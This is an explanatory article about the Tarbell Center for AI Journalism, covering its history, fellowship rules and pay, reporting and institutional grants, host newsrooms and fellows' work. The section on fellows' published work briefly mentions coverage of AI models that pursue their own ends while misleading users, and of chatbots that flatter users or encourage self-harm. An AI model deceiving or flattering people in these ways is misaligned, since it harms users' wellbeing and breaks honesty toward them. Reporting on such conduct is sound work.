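# The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism: Its Fellowship, Newsroom Placements and Grants

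## How the Tarbell Center began and what it is for

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that trains reporters to cover artificial intelligence, pays them while they work in established newsrooms, and gives grants for AI reporting. Its oldest program, the Tarbell Fellowship, lasts a year and includes a nine-month placement as a reporter at a news organisation such as Bloomberg, the Guardian or Time. The center also publishes a news site, Transformer. Cillian Crosson, the founder and executive director, named the organisation after Ida Tarbell, the American journalist who investigated John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil in the early 1900s.

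Ida Tarbell grew up in the Pennsylvania oil country and became one of the reform-minded "muckraking" journalists of the Progressive Era, according to the Library of Congress' *Standard Oil, Tariffs, and Ida Tarbell* (2022). Her editor, Sam McClure, wanted her to write about Rockefeller, whose company, Standard Oil, controlled 75 percent of the market. At first she saw little story in an industry she had known since childhood, according to PBS. In a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan (*38.4*), Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, credited her work with the breakup of Standard Oil and said the Tarbell Center would love to see more work like it in other areas.

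The Tarbell Center, which takes its name from journalism, came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. The movement's donors fund much of the work on AI risk.

### From Training for Good to the Tarbell Center

Crosson studied mathematics and English literature at Trinity College Dublin and spent two years as a primary school teacher. In 2021 he joined the incubation program of Charity Entrepreneurship, a group that helps people start nonprofits, where he met Jan-Willem van Putten and Steve Thompson. The three founded Training for Good and announced it on 6 October 2021, according to the *Training for Good* archive on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. In the announcement, Training for Good argued that many committed effective altruists were struggling to find useful careers and that better training could help.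 A $175,000 seed grant funded the launch.

The Tarbell Fellowship began as an experiment by Training for Good, a careers organisation whose four planned first-year pilots did not involve journalism. One taught people who earn in order to donate how to negotiate a higher salary. The others dealt with civil service careers, grantmaking, and executives new to effective altruism. The founders gave themselves until September 2022 to see first signs of impact, and said they would otherwise consider changing course or closing. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* profile, the organisation ran six programs in nine months, then dropped them all in favour of two fellowships it thought more promising, one for careers in European technology policy and the other for journalists. The biographies the three founders published in 2021 list teaching, consulting and corporate training,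 but no newsroom work.

Accounts of when the fellowship started differ, even among the center's own texts. Some give 2022, when applications opened, and others give 2023, when the first cohort began. Crosson, who posts on the EA Forum as Cillian_ (2022), invited the first applications on 2 September 2022 in *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open (one-year journalism programme)*, for a program that would begin on 1 March 2023. Tarbell's statement that Crosson "founded Tarbell in 2022" is true only of the program, since there was no separate organisation until Training for Good split up in 2024.

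The first call for applications sought journalists with up to five years' experience who wanted to cover neglected subjects "such as global poverty and existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and did not single out AI. More than 950 people applied. A year later, Cillian_ (2023) wrote in *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* that seven were selected, while Tarbell counted five full-time fellows in a funding appeal for 2024. The figures are consistent if the other two fellows were part-time. Of the five, three worked at Time, one worked at Coda, and one freelanced for the New Yorker.

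Those fellows' later work and plans show how broad the program was then. Time hired one, who expected to cover global development for her whole career, and Semafor hired another, who expected to cover nuclear policy and national security. The New Yorker freelancer was writing about intimate partner violence and had earlier published an investigation of nursing homes. Of the four whose plans Tarbell described, only one planned to focus on AI risk, and he was supported by philanthropic money rather than a newsroom salary.

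The program soon narrowed its focus to AI. On 28 September 2023 Crosson opened applications for a second cohort, for people "interested in covering artificial intelligence", and in its appeal for 2024 the program promised to support only AI reporting. Late in 2023 Training for Good began hiring a director for a new body, Talos, which would take over the European policy fellowship in 2024. The journalism program became Training for Good's other successor. Crosson ran both for a time, then left the executive post at Talos Network to concentrate on Tarbell.

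The legal change came after the practical one. For a while Tarbell still operated under the name Training for Good, with the Players Philanthropy Fund in Maryland as its fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations for a project without charitable status of its own. Tarbell is now an independent American public charity, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Inc. It adopted the longer name around the time of this change. Job advertisements from July 2024 use only the name "Tarbell", and by September 2025 the organisation was raising money as the Tarbell Center.

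### New programs, and a publication

In its appeal for 2024, Tarbell proposed two additions to the fellowship: Tarbell Voices, a six-month pilot offering training and editing to 10 to 20 people writing about AI, and a three-day conference in Oxford for up to 50 journalists. By July 2024 Tarbell was describing a different set of programs, and the conference was now one of several projects that a new manager might take on. The additions that lasted were residencies, which fund established writers for longer work on AI, and small reporting grants. Tarbell added larger grants to whole newsrooms in its plans for 2026.

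Transformer began as a private weekly summary of AI news, which Hashim sent for a year to several hundred people in government, academia and nonprofits. He had been a news editor at the Economist and head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. He opened the summary to the public in 2024, as one of the center's first two journalists in residence. In his launch post, he called Transformer "unashamedly opinionated", said that AI needed regulation, and listed his past jobs and the residency's funding as possible sources of bias.

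About a year later Hashim announced that Transformer would no longer be a mostly one-person newsletter. He had hired a managing editor from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area and an opinion editor. The site began to run reported features as well as the weekly digest, and it now lists six staff. Transformer's stated position is that there is a large enough chance to take seriously that "transformative AI", meaning tools that would radically reshape society, will arrive in the coming decades, and that such tools could endanger society as a whole. Its staff disagree on other questions, and the site also publishes opinion pieces by outside writers.

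A fellow at Bloomberg answers to Bloomberg's editors, who have no stake in the center's view of AI. Transformer is unusual because the center publishes it and its editor sits on the center's leadership team, although the site says it keeps its editorial independence from both the center and its funders.

### How large it is now

In autumn 2025 the center had nine full-time staff and hoped to have more than 15 by the end of 2026, its operations director, Sawyer Bernath, wrote in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (2025). Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists a team of 12 in October 2026. In its 2025 funding appeal, Tarbell sought an additional $6.4 million to grow in 2026, partly by taking 20 fellows a year instead of 16 and doubling its yearly reporting grants to $800,000.

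By September 2025 Tarbell said it had supported more than 50 journalists. This total comprised 25 fellowship placements, at least 25 grant-funded projects and three residencies, so it appears to be a count of awards and may include some people twice. Tarbell's targets have grown faster than its staff. An earlier fundraiser aimed for 1,000 high-quality stories in major outlets by 2029, and for a size and impact comparable to those of the Pulitzer Center, a much older funder of reporting. The 2025 appeal aimed for 10,000 stories by 2030. Marcus Abramovitch, whose review Manifund reprints, donated despite worrying that the center wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective in doing so, though he added that he had not done many calculations.

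### Journalism as a way to reduce AI risk

In 2023, Crosson justified paying for reporters by arguing that people who wanted to reduce the risks from advanced AI were neglecting journalism as a career. He wrote that reporters can lead the public debate, get people to engage with particular policy proposals and safety standards, and hold the major AI companies accountable in public. Tarbell (2025) repeated the argument almost word for word when it advertised the 2026 fellowship on the EA Forum.

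Tarbell's 2025 funding appeal gives more detail on how this might work. AI companies have published safety policies that are not binding where no law requires them, and reporters who notice broken promises can deter companies from breaking them. Investigations can also show who is paying for what when companies lobby. The appeal cites the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and a political fund called Leading the Future as examples. It also discusses "warning shots", smaller incidents that give early evidence of a worse danger. A reporter who knows the field may recognise one that a generalist would miss or dismiss as a curiosity, and explain its importance to officials.

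The center thinks newsrooms will not do this work unaided, because investigations are expensive and news organisations are short of money. Even a good technology desk tends to spend its time on product launches and funding deals. Hashim told Filan that money was the main obstacle, and that many people were able and willing to do the work. He also said that many AI researchers thought machines able to do nearly everything a human can might be only a few years off, while most journalists regarded such talk as marketing. He called the journalists' scepticism justified, given how often technologists have promised to change the world, but wanted reporters at least to ask how the economy or politics would change if the researchers were right.

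Bernath defends choosing traditional news outlets over podcasts and video, arguing that people learn of distant events either from press releases, which are biased towards whoever issues them, or from professional reporters, whose work most other commentary builds on. Even readers who think a newspaper is slanted will believe its report of an earthquake. This is a good argument for reporting in general, but it carries less weight for AI risk because Bernath limits the claim to specific, isolated events. The claim excludes analysis, framing and the choice of what to cover, and that choice is much of what the center hopes to change.

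Tarbell describes its mission more mildly to the general public, as supporting journalism "that helps society navigate the emergence of increasingly advanced AI". It says society needs better information to decide who builds the technology and who benefits from it. It also says that it chooses whom to fund on merit and understanding, "not ideological alignment", and that journalists follow their own investigations. On a page for small donors, Tarbell does mention many experts' fear that uncontrollable AI could cause human extinction, but only after deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and scams. The page also says that AI companies' talk of human-level AI may be hype.

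Both versions include a promise to hold AI companies to account, but the public one leaves out the hope of influencing policy. That hope was plainest early on, when Charity Entrepreneurship recorded Training for Good's expectation that its first journalists would "encourage the adoption of effective regulation." An organisation that expects its reporters to have that effect is at least close to advocacy, regardless of what it allows them to write.

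Bernath denies that the center is an advocacy group and says that it often funds reporting its staff disagree with. One reason is that the staff are probably wrong about some things and would not find out if they backed only people who agree with them. Another is that editors want far more stories about ordinary AI topics than about extinction. The third is that if the center placed believers in every newsroom and had them all write about superintelligence, critics would accuse it of manipulating the press, and Bernath says they would be right. That would damage both the center and the cause of reducing AI risk. In this last reason, neutrality is partly a means to that cause, whereas the first reason would hold for any honest funder of journalism.

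Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and worries about its risks, was unsure in November 2025 whether AI journalism needed more investment, or whether people trying to do it needed fellowships. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, his guide for donors, he wrote that technology reporting was growing daily and that he never had trouble finding material. He was still fine with giving the center "a bunch more funding" because the sums per person were small and could help someone get started, journalism in general needed to be better, and the center seemed "pretty unique". He also knew of at least one person it had sponsored who went on to do good work in the area.

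His doubt is about quantity, and the center can concede much of it. Hashim had already told Filan that there was more AI news than he would have expected a couple of years before. But the center claims that certain kinds of story go unwritten, above all slow investigations. The amount of AI news doesn't show whether that is true, or whether the reporting is any good. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several of the center's journalists had approached for articles, praised their work in a review, reprinted by Manifund, that recommended a donation to the center. He wrote that they had read the paper they were asking about, asked critical questions, and made far fewer factual errors than the journalists he usually dealt with, though they were often less experienced.

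## Applying for a fellowship or a grant

The center pays individual reporters through fellowships, reporting grants and residencies. In October 2026 it also began offering much larger sums to newsrooms and media ventures. The fellowship has the most demanding application. Its 2027–28 round closed on 22 November 2026, so new applicants must wait for the next one, but the 2027–28 rules are the best guide to what the center will want.

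### Who can become a fellow

The fellowship is for "journalists and subject-matter experts interested in covering artificial intelligence", according to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* page, so a machine learning researcher or policy analyst who has never worked in a newsroom can apply. In the previous round, the center preferred but did not require newsroom experience, including work on a student newspaper, according to Mediabistro's job listing, *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*. A background in technology journalism, machine learning research or AI governance was also a plus. The center wanted people who could write concise copy to tight deadlines, take criticism, and keep cold-emailing sources despite repeated rejection. It encouraged candidates who did not meet all of these criteria to apply anyway.

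The center used to be more open about the outlook it hoped to find in applicants. For the 2025 round, it described ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later, it described them as "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". In the opening line of the 2027–28 call, it mentions only an interest in covering AI. The center wrote the two earlier descriptions for effective altruists, so the difference in audience may explain some of the change.

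The right to work is a harder barrier. As of September 2026, the partner newsrooms were in Hong Kong, London, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington, and the center aims the program mainly at people who can already work in one of those places. It would like to sponsor visas when it can, but warns that this is uncommon and needs the newsroom's approval. The center sounded more welcoming a year earlier, when the listings site Opportunities for Africans carried its invitation to "rising journalism talent from around the globe", but even then some placements required the right to work in the UK or the US. A reporter in Nairobi or Delhi who doesn't have the right to work in one of the host cities is unlikely to get a fellowship.

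Fellows must also do the program full-time, and the center tells them not to combine it with a graduate degree or other training. The program starts with AI Journalism Fundamentals, a full-time remote course that runs from 7 June to 6 August 2027, so a master's student whose degree continues into July would have a clash. A week-long summit follows, provisionally on 16–20 August, and the placement lasts from September 2027 to May 2028, with a possible extension of another year. A staff reporter would need to resign or negotiate leave of about a year.

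### How the center selects fellows

Applications for the 2027–28 round opened on 28 September 2026. According to Opportunities for Africans, the application for the 2026 round took less than an hour and consisted of a CV, short answers and one to three writing samples. There was no mention of published articles, so a researcher's essay or a policy report would apparently be acceptable.

Candidates who pass the first stage take a work test, in December 2026 or January 2027 for the current round. The 2026 test took two to four hours and was meant to measure how well a person would do in a newsroom covering AI. Mediabistro describes it as a timed writing task. *Tarbell Fellow*, a 2022 careers notice from NYU Journalism, describes a five-stage process for the fellowship's first round. The first test task was a short project on the topics a candidate would like to cover and how the fellowship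 would advance their career, followed by a half-hour recorded interview.

The center then interviews candidates in January and February 2027, and partner newsrooms interview them in February and March. In the 2026 round, each candidate had one hour with a member of the center's staff and one to three interviews with possible host newsrooms. Candidates therefore have to persuade both the center and an editor, and subject experts should be ready to show that they can report as well as explain. The center will choose its fellows in late March.

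Candidates who went through every stage of the 2026 round spent at most nine hours on it, not counting preparation. Fewer than one in a hundred applicants won a place in the first round. The center now takes more than twice as many fellows, though the number of applicants may have grown too. It holds information sessions while applications are open, and for the 2026 round it scheduled them by time zone so that people in Asia and Australia could attend at a reasonable hour.

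### What fellows earn

Pay has risen sharply over three rounds. The rounds follow one another without a gap, although the center has changed how it labels them.

| Round | Program dates | Fellows | Senior fellows | Experience needed for senior pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | June 2025 to June 2026 | up to $50,000 | – | – |
| 2026 | June 2026 to May 2027 | $60,000–80,000 | $90,000–110,000 | 5 years |
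| 2027–28 | June 2027 to May 2028 | $75,000–120,000 | $115,000–135,000 | 7 years |

The maximum pay for an ordinary fellow has more than doubled since 2025, but few beginners will receive it. An ordinary fellow's pay depended on location in the 2026 round. In 2027–28 it depends on the cost of living in the host city and on years of professional experience, so a recent graduate can expect closer to $75,000.

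The figures may not be strictly comparable. In 2025 and 2026 they were stipends for the nine-month placement. The center calls the 2027–28 sums both a stipend and a salary, so a candidate should ask whether they are annual rates or totals for the nine months. A candidate may also want to ask whether the summer is paid, because the 2026 stipend covered the placement and the full-time course comes before it.

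A reporter with six years' experience could compete for a senior fellowship in the 2026 round, when the threshold was five years and the pay was $90,000 to $110,000. For 2027–28 the threshold is seven years, so a reporter with the same experience can only be an ordinary fellow, at $75,000 to $120,000. She might earn more than the old senior maximum if she is placed in an expensive city such as New York, or less than the old senior minimum in a cheaper one. If she waits a year, she will have enough experience for a senior fellowship, provided the center does not raise the threshold again.

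The center reserves the senior rate for fellows with the strongest records of achievement, so seven years' experience does not guarantee it. Senior fellows may also have extra work. In the 2026 round, they spent about five hours a week on mentoring and workshops during the ten-week course.

The threshold has risen as the program has opened to more experienced journalists. In 2022, applicants could have no more than five years' experience. In the 2026 round, Tarbell advertised for "early and mid-career journalists" and required at least five years' experience for senior pay.

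### Reporting grants and residencies

A reporting grant pays for particular stories and lets the reporter stay in their job. The round that opened in June 2026 offered $1,000 to $20,000 to freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world, according to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*. Chris Roush runs Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Applications closed on 12 July. The center wanted proposals in six areas:

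- accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced systems
- AI policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- AI in government and militaries
- the effects of AI on labour
- AI developments in China

The list of topics has changed a little. In the round that closed on 14 September 2025, the center was already interested in AI companies, policymaking, government and military use, and explanations of what AI can do, Talking Biz News reported. It also wanted analysis of trends that might show whether and how AI would reshape society. There was no separate category for labour or China, and the largest grant was $15,000. By the next round, which closed on 8 March 2026, the center had adopted the six areas and raised the maximum to $20,000, according to the funding listings site fundsforNGOs. Labour stories could draw on workers' experiences, the spread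 of AI through an industry or measured effects on productivity, according to Creative Writing News, another listings site. There are three deadlines in ten months, so a reporter who misses one may not have long to wait.

Grants can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's own time. For freelancers, this may matter more than travel or records fees, because the main cost of a long investigation is the income they lose from other work. The center mainly funds written journalism but considers other formats. The Council for the Advancement of Science Writing (CASW) quotes it as wanting the work to appear in established outlets, so a reporting grant is probably a poor way to start a personal newsletter.

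Applicants do not need an outlet when they apply. In the September 2025 round, they needed a letter of interest from an editor before the center would release the money, and the publication had to be able to accept grant funding for stories, according to *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*, a notice from the Global Forum for Media Development. For example, a freelancer in Manila who wants to spend two months reporting on how call centres are replacing staff with AI can apply under labour, budget for her own time, and look for an editor while she waits. If she wins the grant but no suitable publication wants the story, she may never receive the money. She would do better to ask an editor before she applies whether the publication is interested and takes outside funding.

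The center seeks experienced journalists for its grants, including editors and producers, and particularly encourages those with an investigative background. Experience of covering AI helps but is not necessary. Applicants for the March 2026 round had to show original journalism of similar depth to what they proposed, along with a realistic budget and plan. According to fundsforNGOs, assessors also weighed feasibility, reporting approach and use of resources. Granted AI, a grant-search service, lists potential impact and reach to influential audiences among the criteria as well. If that is right, a trade publication that legislators read might be a better place to publish a story than a larger general one. The earlier grant-funded stories on the center's website give a better idea of the expected scale than the listings do.

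The listings also contain mistakes. For the July 2026 round, GFMD described eligible applicants as cross-border teams researching European animal welfare, presumably text left over from another grant.

Residencies give senior journalists time and resources for in-depth work. They are much rarer than the other awards to individuals, and the center had given only three by September 2025. Hashim's residency led to a publication, Transformer, so the center seems flexible about the form the work takes. A writer planning a book or a long investigation could reasonably ask about a residency, but it would be risky to plan a year around getting one.

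### Institutional grants

On 4 October 2026, Semafor's media editor broke the news that the center is pledging $10 million by the end of 2027 for coverage of AI by mainstream and independent outlets, its newest program (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The center announced the next day that it would give at least $10 million, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). Existing outlets can use the money for new reporting teams, investigative units or sections devoted to AI. It can also pay for a new series or a new media venture. Applications for the current round close on 11 December 2026.

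The first two awards involve NPR, the American public radio network. "Machine Gods", a video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, receives $480,000. Newton and Roose, who formerly hosted the podcast "Hard Fork", planned to launch the show in October in partnership with NPR, with two free episodes a week. NPR's Power and Influence team receives $250,000 to expand its reporting on how AI intersects with politics, money and power. The center announced both awards as it opened applications, so they are weak evidence of how an unknown outlet will fare in open competition. Newton had also worked with the center before, through his newsletter, Platformer.

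The priorities for grants to institutions overlap with those for reporting grants but are wider. Both lists include accountability reporting on frontier companies, explainers, labour and China. For institutions, the center adds investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, reporting on AI incidents, and AI's "transformative potential", and it specifies policy in the US, the UK and the EU. Government and military use of AI is one of the six areas for individual reporters but is not a separate priority for institutions. The recipient newsroom makes all editorial decisions, but the center's priorities affect which proposals get money (see the later discussion of its funders).

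Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, and a few projects could receive several million, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). After the NPR awards, $9.27 million of the pledge remains. That would pay for 18 grants of $500,000 or 185 of $50,000, and a single multimillion-dollar award would take a large part of it. A newsroom's request for $100,000 is therefore modest, though it is five times the largest grant available to an individual reporter.

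Abu-Fadel's article, which an AI drafted from Semafor's report and human editors revised, also puts the center's previous giving at about $400,000 over four years. That cannot be the cost of all its programs, because sixteen fellows at up to $50,000 each could cost $800,000 in one year. The figure may cover only reporting grants, but even that is hard to reconcile with what the center implied in its 2025 appeal, that those grants had already reached $400,000 a year. Either way, the new fund is far larger than anything the center has previously offered to newsrooms or freelancers.

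### Which route suits whom

The fellowship suits beginners best, since the grants and residencies all go to people who have already done substantial work. The last two rounds opened in November 2025 and September 2026, which suggests that the next will open in the autumn of 2027. The months before it are best spent writing two or three good pieces and practising working to a deadline. Young journalists may also find it hard to show knowledge of AI. AI researchers who want to change career can prepare in the same way, but their difficulty will be showing an aptitude for reporting.

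An experienced reporter's choice between a fellowship and a grant depends mostly on their current job. A reporter with a secure post who wants to pursue a single investigation has little reason to leave for a nine-month placement, and can apply for a reporting grant while staying on staff. A fellowship would be more useful to a reporter who covers another subject and wants to move to AI, because it offers training and a year on the subject, paid at the senior rate if their record is strong enough.

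Reporting grants are open to freelancers wherever they live, and are the realistic option for those without the right to work in the US, the UK or Hong Kong. Freelancers who have that right can also consider a fellowship. Fellowships in the 2027–28 round pay at least $75,000, compared with a maximum of $20,000 for a reporting grant, but fellows must give up other work for the year.

An editor who wants to hire a team or start a series should apply for an institutional grant. The smaller program is enough for one story, and editors can apply to it themselves. An editor who mainly lacks reporters can also offer to host a fellow, whose pay comes from the center.

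## Training, newsroom placements and published work

The current cohort's year began on 8 June 2026 with AI Journalism Fundamentals, the center's remote course, which was to run until 14 August. A week together in the San Francisco Bay Area came next, and the fellows were due in their newsrooms from September 2026 to May 2027. Opportunities for Youth (2025), a listings site, published this schedule while applications were open.

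### AI Journalism Fundamentals

At first, fellows could do the training alongside a job. In its appeal for 2024, Tarbell planned about 10 hours a week from March to May, with lectures, readings and writing assignments on the technical basics of AI and on its governance. For the 2025 round, the course took ten weeks, at 10 to 40 hours a week, and the center had added journalism to the subjects, according to Opportunities for Africans. The course has been full-time since 2026. Ten weeks at 40 hours is 400 hours, about three times what the 2024 plan required. The 2027 course will be a week shorter. The center calls the whole training period three months, but it lasts eleven weeks, including the summit and a free week before it.

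The center advertises the course by its broad subjects and methods, without a weekly syllabus. The best clue to the content is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Program Director, Fellowship*, an advertisement from early 2026 for someone to run the program and shape its curriculum. Candidates with a background in AI had to understand three technical ideas:

- transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots
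- scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve as developers add data and computing power
- evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves

They also needed to know about responsible scaling policies, which are safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, and compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centers it needs. The course probably covers much of this. A reporter who understands evaluations, for example, can ask a company whether it tested the model it released or an earlier version. But the center was equally willing to hire a journalist without this knowledge, so the advertisement is only a rough guide to the syllabus.

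Less detail is available about the reporting half of the training. According to *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026), fellows get feedback and mentoring from experienced journalists. For Tarbell Voices, its 2024 pilot for other writers, the center planned workshops on pitching, research and preliminary interviews, and journalistic writing. A machine learning researcher who joins the fellowship without newsroom experience would need to learn the same skills.

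The center grades the fellows' assignments, but the grades probably have little effect on placements because newsrooms interview candidates months before the course starts.

Past speakers at the course and summit include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Kevin Roose, then of the New York Times, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, according to Mediabistro's *Program Director Fellowship*, another copy of the job advertisement. Senior reporters from the Financial Times, Bloomberg and Time have also spoken. Fellows meet people they may later want to quote. Some of these speakers have a stake in the subject. Clark, for example, co-founded Anthropic, which fellows cover. Roose's new show has since won an institutional grant from the center.

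### The summit

In 2024 the center planned a two-week summit of talks, workshops and networking in Oxford and London, from 17 to 28 June, between the course and the placements. In 2025 it moved the summit to San Francisco and cut it to a week, but kept much the same format. The center pays for travel and accommodation. San Francisco is convenient for reporters who will be covering OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters there. For 2027 the center promises a week in person but has not yet named the place.

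### How a placement works

For the 2024 placements, the center expected most fellows to work on a technology or politics desk. It arranged each placement according to the fellow's skills and the newsroom's needs. Its partnerships director, Leah Harrison, spent more than two decades at Bloomberg as a reporter, newsroom trainer and managing editor.

The host's editors direct the fellows' work, according to people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge. They spoke to Tani (2025) for *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, but none would discuss the arrangements on the record. The Verge largely treats its fellows like junior employees. Crosson told Tani that the center never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which is otherwise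 critical of the program, reports that hosts put fellows' stories through the same fact-checking as anyone else's.

The center pays the fellow, so the host newsroom gains a reporter without adding a salary. NBC News took on its fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs the following month.

A placement can continue after the nine months if the fellow and the host both want it to. For the 2025 round, Tarbell said it was open to funding extensions "up to 24 months". It now offers the possibility of one more year. Some former fellows have taken Tarbell-funded 12-month extensions at their host newsrooms. An extension is weaker evidence than a job offer that the newsroom values the reporter, because a host could keep someone for 21 months without paying a salary.

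At least one placement failed. Semafor had a fellow on staff in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani, Semafor's media editor, disclosed this but gave no reason, so the problem could have been the fellow, the newsroom or the outside funding. Semafor had earlier hired a member of the first cohort, so it had no general objection to people from the program.

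### Cohorts and host newsrooms

The fellowship has roughly tripled in size since 2023, but the exact numbers are uncertain for two of the four years. The Washington Examiner reports seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, but Lynette Bye writes on the *AI Journalist* page of her website that she was one of eight in 2024. One person may have left, or the two counts may treat part-time fellows differently.

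The best available figure for 2026 is the Tarbell Center's target of 20 fellows, five of them senior. The center repeats the figure in its job advertisement, saying the 20 were chosen from more than 1,600 applicants, but it published the advertisement before it had finished interviewing. In the same advertisement, the center writes of growing "from 15 to 30+ fellows annually".

| Cohort | Fellows | Host newsrooms |
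|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 full-time | Time (three fellows), Coda; one fellow freelanced for the New Yorker |
| 2024 | 7 or 8 | Time, MIT Technology Review, The Information, Lawfare, Euractiv, Ars Technica |
| 2025 | 16 | Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News, Time, MIT Technology Review, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times, The Information, the South China Morning Post, ChinaTalk; Semafor, briefly. Also announced: Platformer, The Dispatch, Euractiv, Lawfare, Understanding AI |
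| 2026 | 20 planned | No confirmed list; for partner newsrooms, see below |

The 2025 row lists five outlets separately because the center announced them while still taking applications, and a host can drop out before a placement starts. The early list of twelve hosts did not include Bloomberg, the Guardian or NBC News, so the center evidently found some of its best-known hosts later.

The program depended on Time in its first year, but the second cohort went mostly to specialist publications, including Lawfare, which covers national security law; Euractiv, which covers European Union policy; and The Information, which sells business news about technology companies to subscribers. Time remained a host in 2024 and 2025, but Tani counts only four fellows there in total. If that count is right, one fellow probably stayed for a second year.

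The 2025 hosts were far more varied, including a broadcaster, a Hong Kong newspaper and a financial news agency. The center had also lined up The Dispatch, a conservative American outlet, and small newsletters such as Understanding AI. A fellow's experience at a newsletter with a handful of staff must differ greatly from one at Bloomberg, which has thousands of journalists, so applicants may want to ask which kind of host the center is considering for them.

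By October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism listed many more partners, including NPR, CBS News, CNBC and USA Today. The list also included the Seattle Times and the San Francisco Standard, which cover local news, and Science and Scientific American, which cover science. CBS News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, have hosted fellows. The other partners may not have yet, since a newsroom can interview candidates and take none. In 2025 the center also hoped to recruit the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times.

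Applicants for 2027–28 would benefit if the fellowship grew further. The new program director's first-year task was to double it to more than 30 places a year, on a budget of at least $3.5 million. The center was also considering fellowships in podcasting, documentary and editing, and for writers on the newsletter platform Substack. Only two people were running the fellowship when the center advertised the director's job, and willing newsrooms may be harder to find than good candidates at that size.

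### What fellows have published

Most of the fellows' known work is about AI's present effects and the companies that make it. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 cohort and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Fellows reported on chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, the security of sensitive data, and deepfakes and misinformation. They also covered cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centers' energy use. Models that pursue their own ends while misleading users were another topic, one closer to the center's original concerns. The newspaper published no tally, so its review doesn't show what share of the articles covered each subject.

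The South China Morning Post's fellow, Vincent Chow, has written both favourable and critical stories about AI. In October 2025 Chow reported that a Chinese technology company's research had become more efficient after it adopted AI. A few days later, Chow covered a study which found that AI models could harm people's mental health by praising them too much. The Examiner presents the pair as typical of the "handful" of positive stories it found, whose writers often wrote negative ones as well. An ordinary reporter on the subject would also write both kinds. The first story relied on the company's account of its own results, so it is favourable to AI but not strong evidence that the technology works.

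A fellow at NBC News broke the story of OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. The story became the center's most disputed piece of work (see the next section). Tani writes that fellows have produced newsworthy scoops, and that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. His account is somewhat more credible because he also warns editors against the arrangement, but he gives no examples.

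Bye, from the 2024 cohort, has worked more independently, publishing a newsletter that links to her articles in other outlets. On her website she says she thinks AI is "a big deal" and that it is important for it to go well. She also discloses that her partner works at Google DeepMind, and that Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and advocacy, partly funds the fellowship. By default, she treats casual conversations at social events as off the record or on background, meaning that she may use the information but not identify the speaker. A reporter who socialises with the people she covers needs such rules to protect her sources, but they make it harder for readers to judge where a claim came from.

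In September 2025, the center also listed examples of its placements that included Harry Booth at Time, Aisha Down at the Guardian, Rocket Drew at The Information, Jakub Kraus at Lawfare and Nilesh Christopher at the Los Angeles Times. Some of these fellows may have moved since.

Real-world consequences are hard to trace to particular fellows. The center says an investigation of Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, led to age-related protections on the platform. But it lists this among the achievements of all its programs, so the reporter may have had a grant instead of a fellowship. The center also predicted that the New Yorker freelancer's investigation of nursing homes would probably bring about "major legislative change", but that work predates her fellowship.

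### Work by grant holders and residents

Reporting grants have paid for longer projects, some of them in newsrooms that also host fellows. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico published "AI weapons for Westminster?", about the American defence company Anduril and its ambitions in Britain. MIT Technology Review ran "Power Hungry", on AI and energy. Around the time of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Le Monde published an article on how to evaluate the safety of AI models.

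The residents were already well-established journalists. Nathaniel Popper, a former technology correspondent for the New York Times, spent six months of 2024 studying AI and exploring ideas for journalism projects, then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Yi-Ling Liu, the 2025 resident, had been China editor at Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West, and used the residency to cover subjects including AI in China.

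### Where fellows go afterwards

In September 2025 the center reported that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. It did not say how many people this was, but the figure would match five out of twelve. The first two cohorts had twelve full-time fellows between them, if the Examiner's count of seven for 2024 is right. In a group of twelve, one more hire would have raised the figure to 50%.

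Of the remaining 58%, some were freelancing, some were on extensions that the center funded, and others had taken what the center calls "impactful roles outside of journalism". The center did not say how many people were in each group, or how many of those with jobs were working for their former hosts, which would be the best sign that newsrooms will pay for these reporters themselves. Time hired one member of the first cohort. There is no full public count of how many fellows have stayed in journalism, and the 42% figure predates the end of placements in May 2026 for the 2025 cohort, which was larger than the first two combined.

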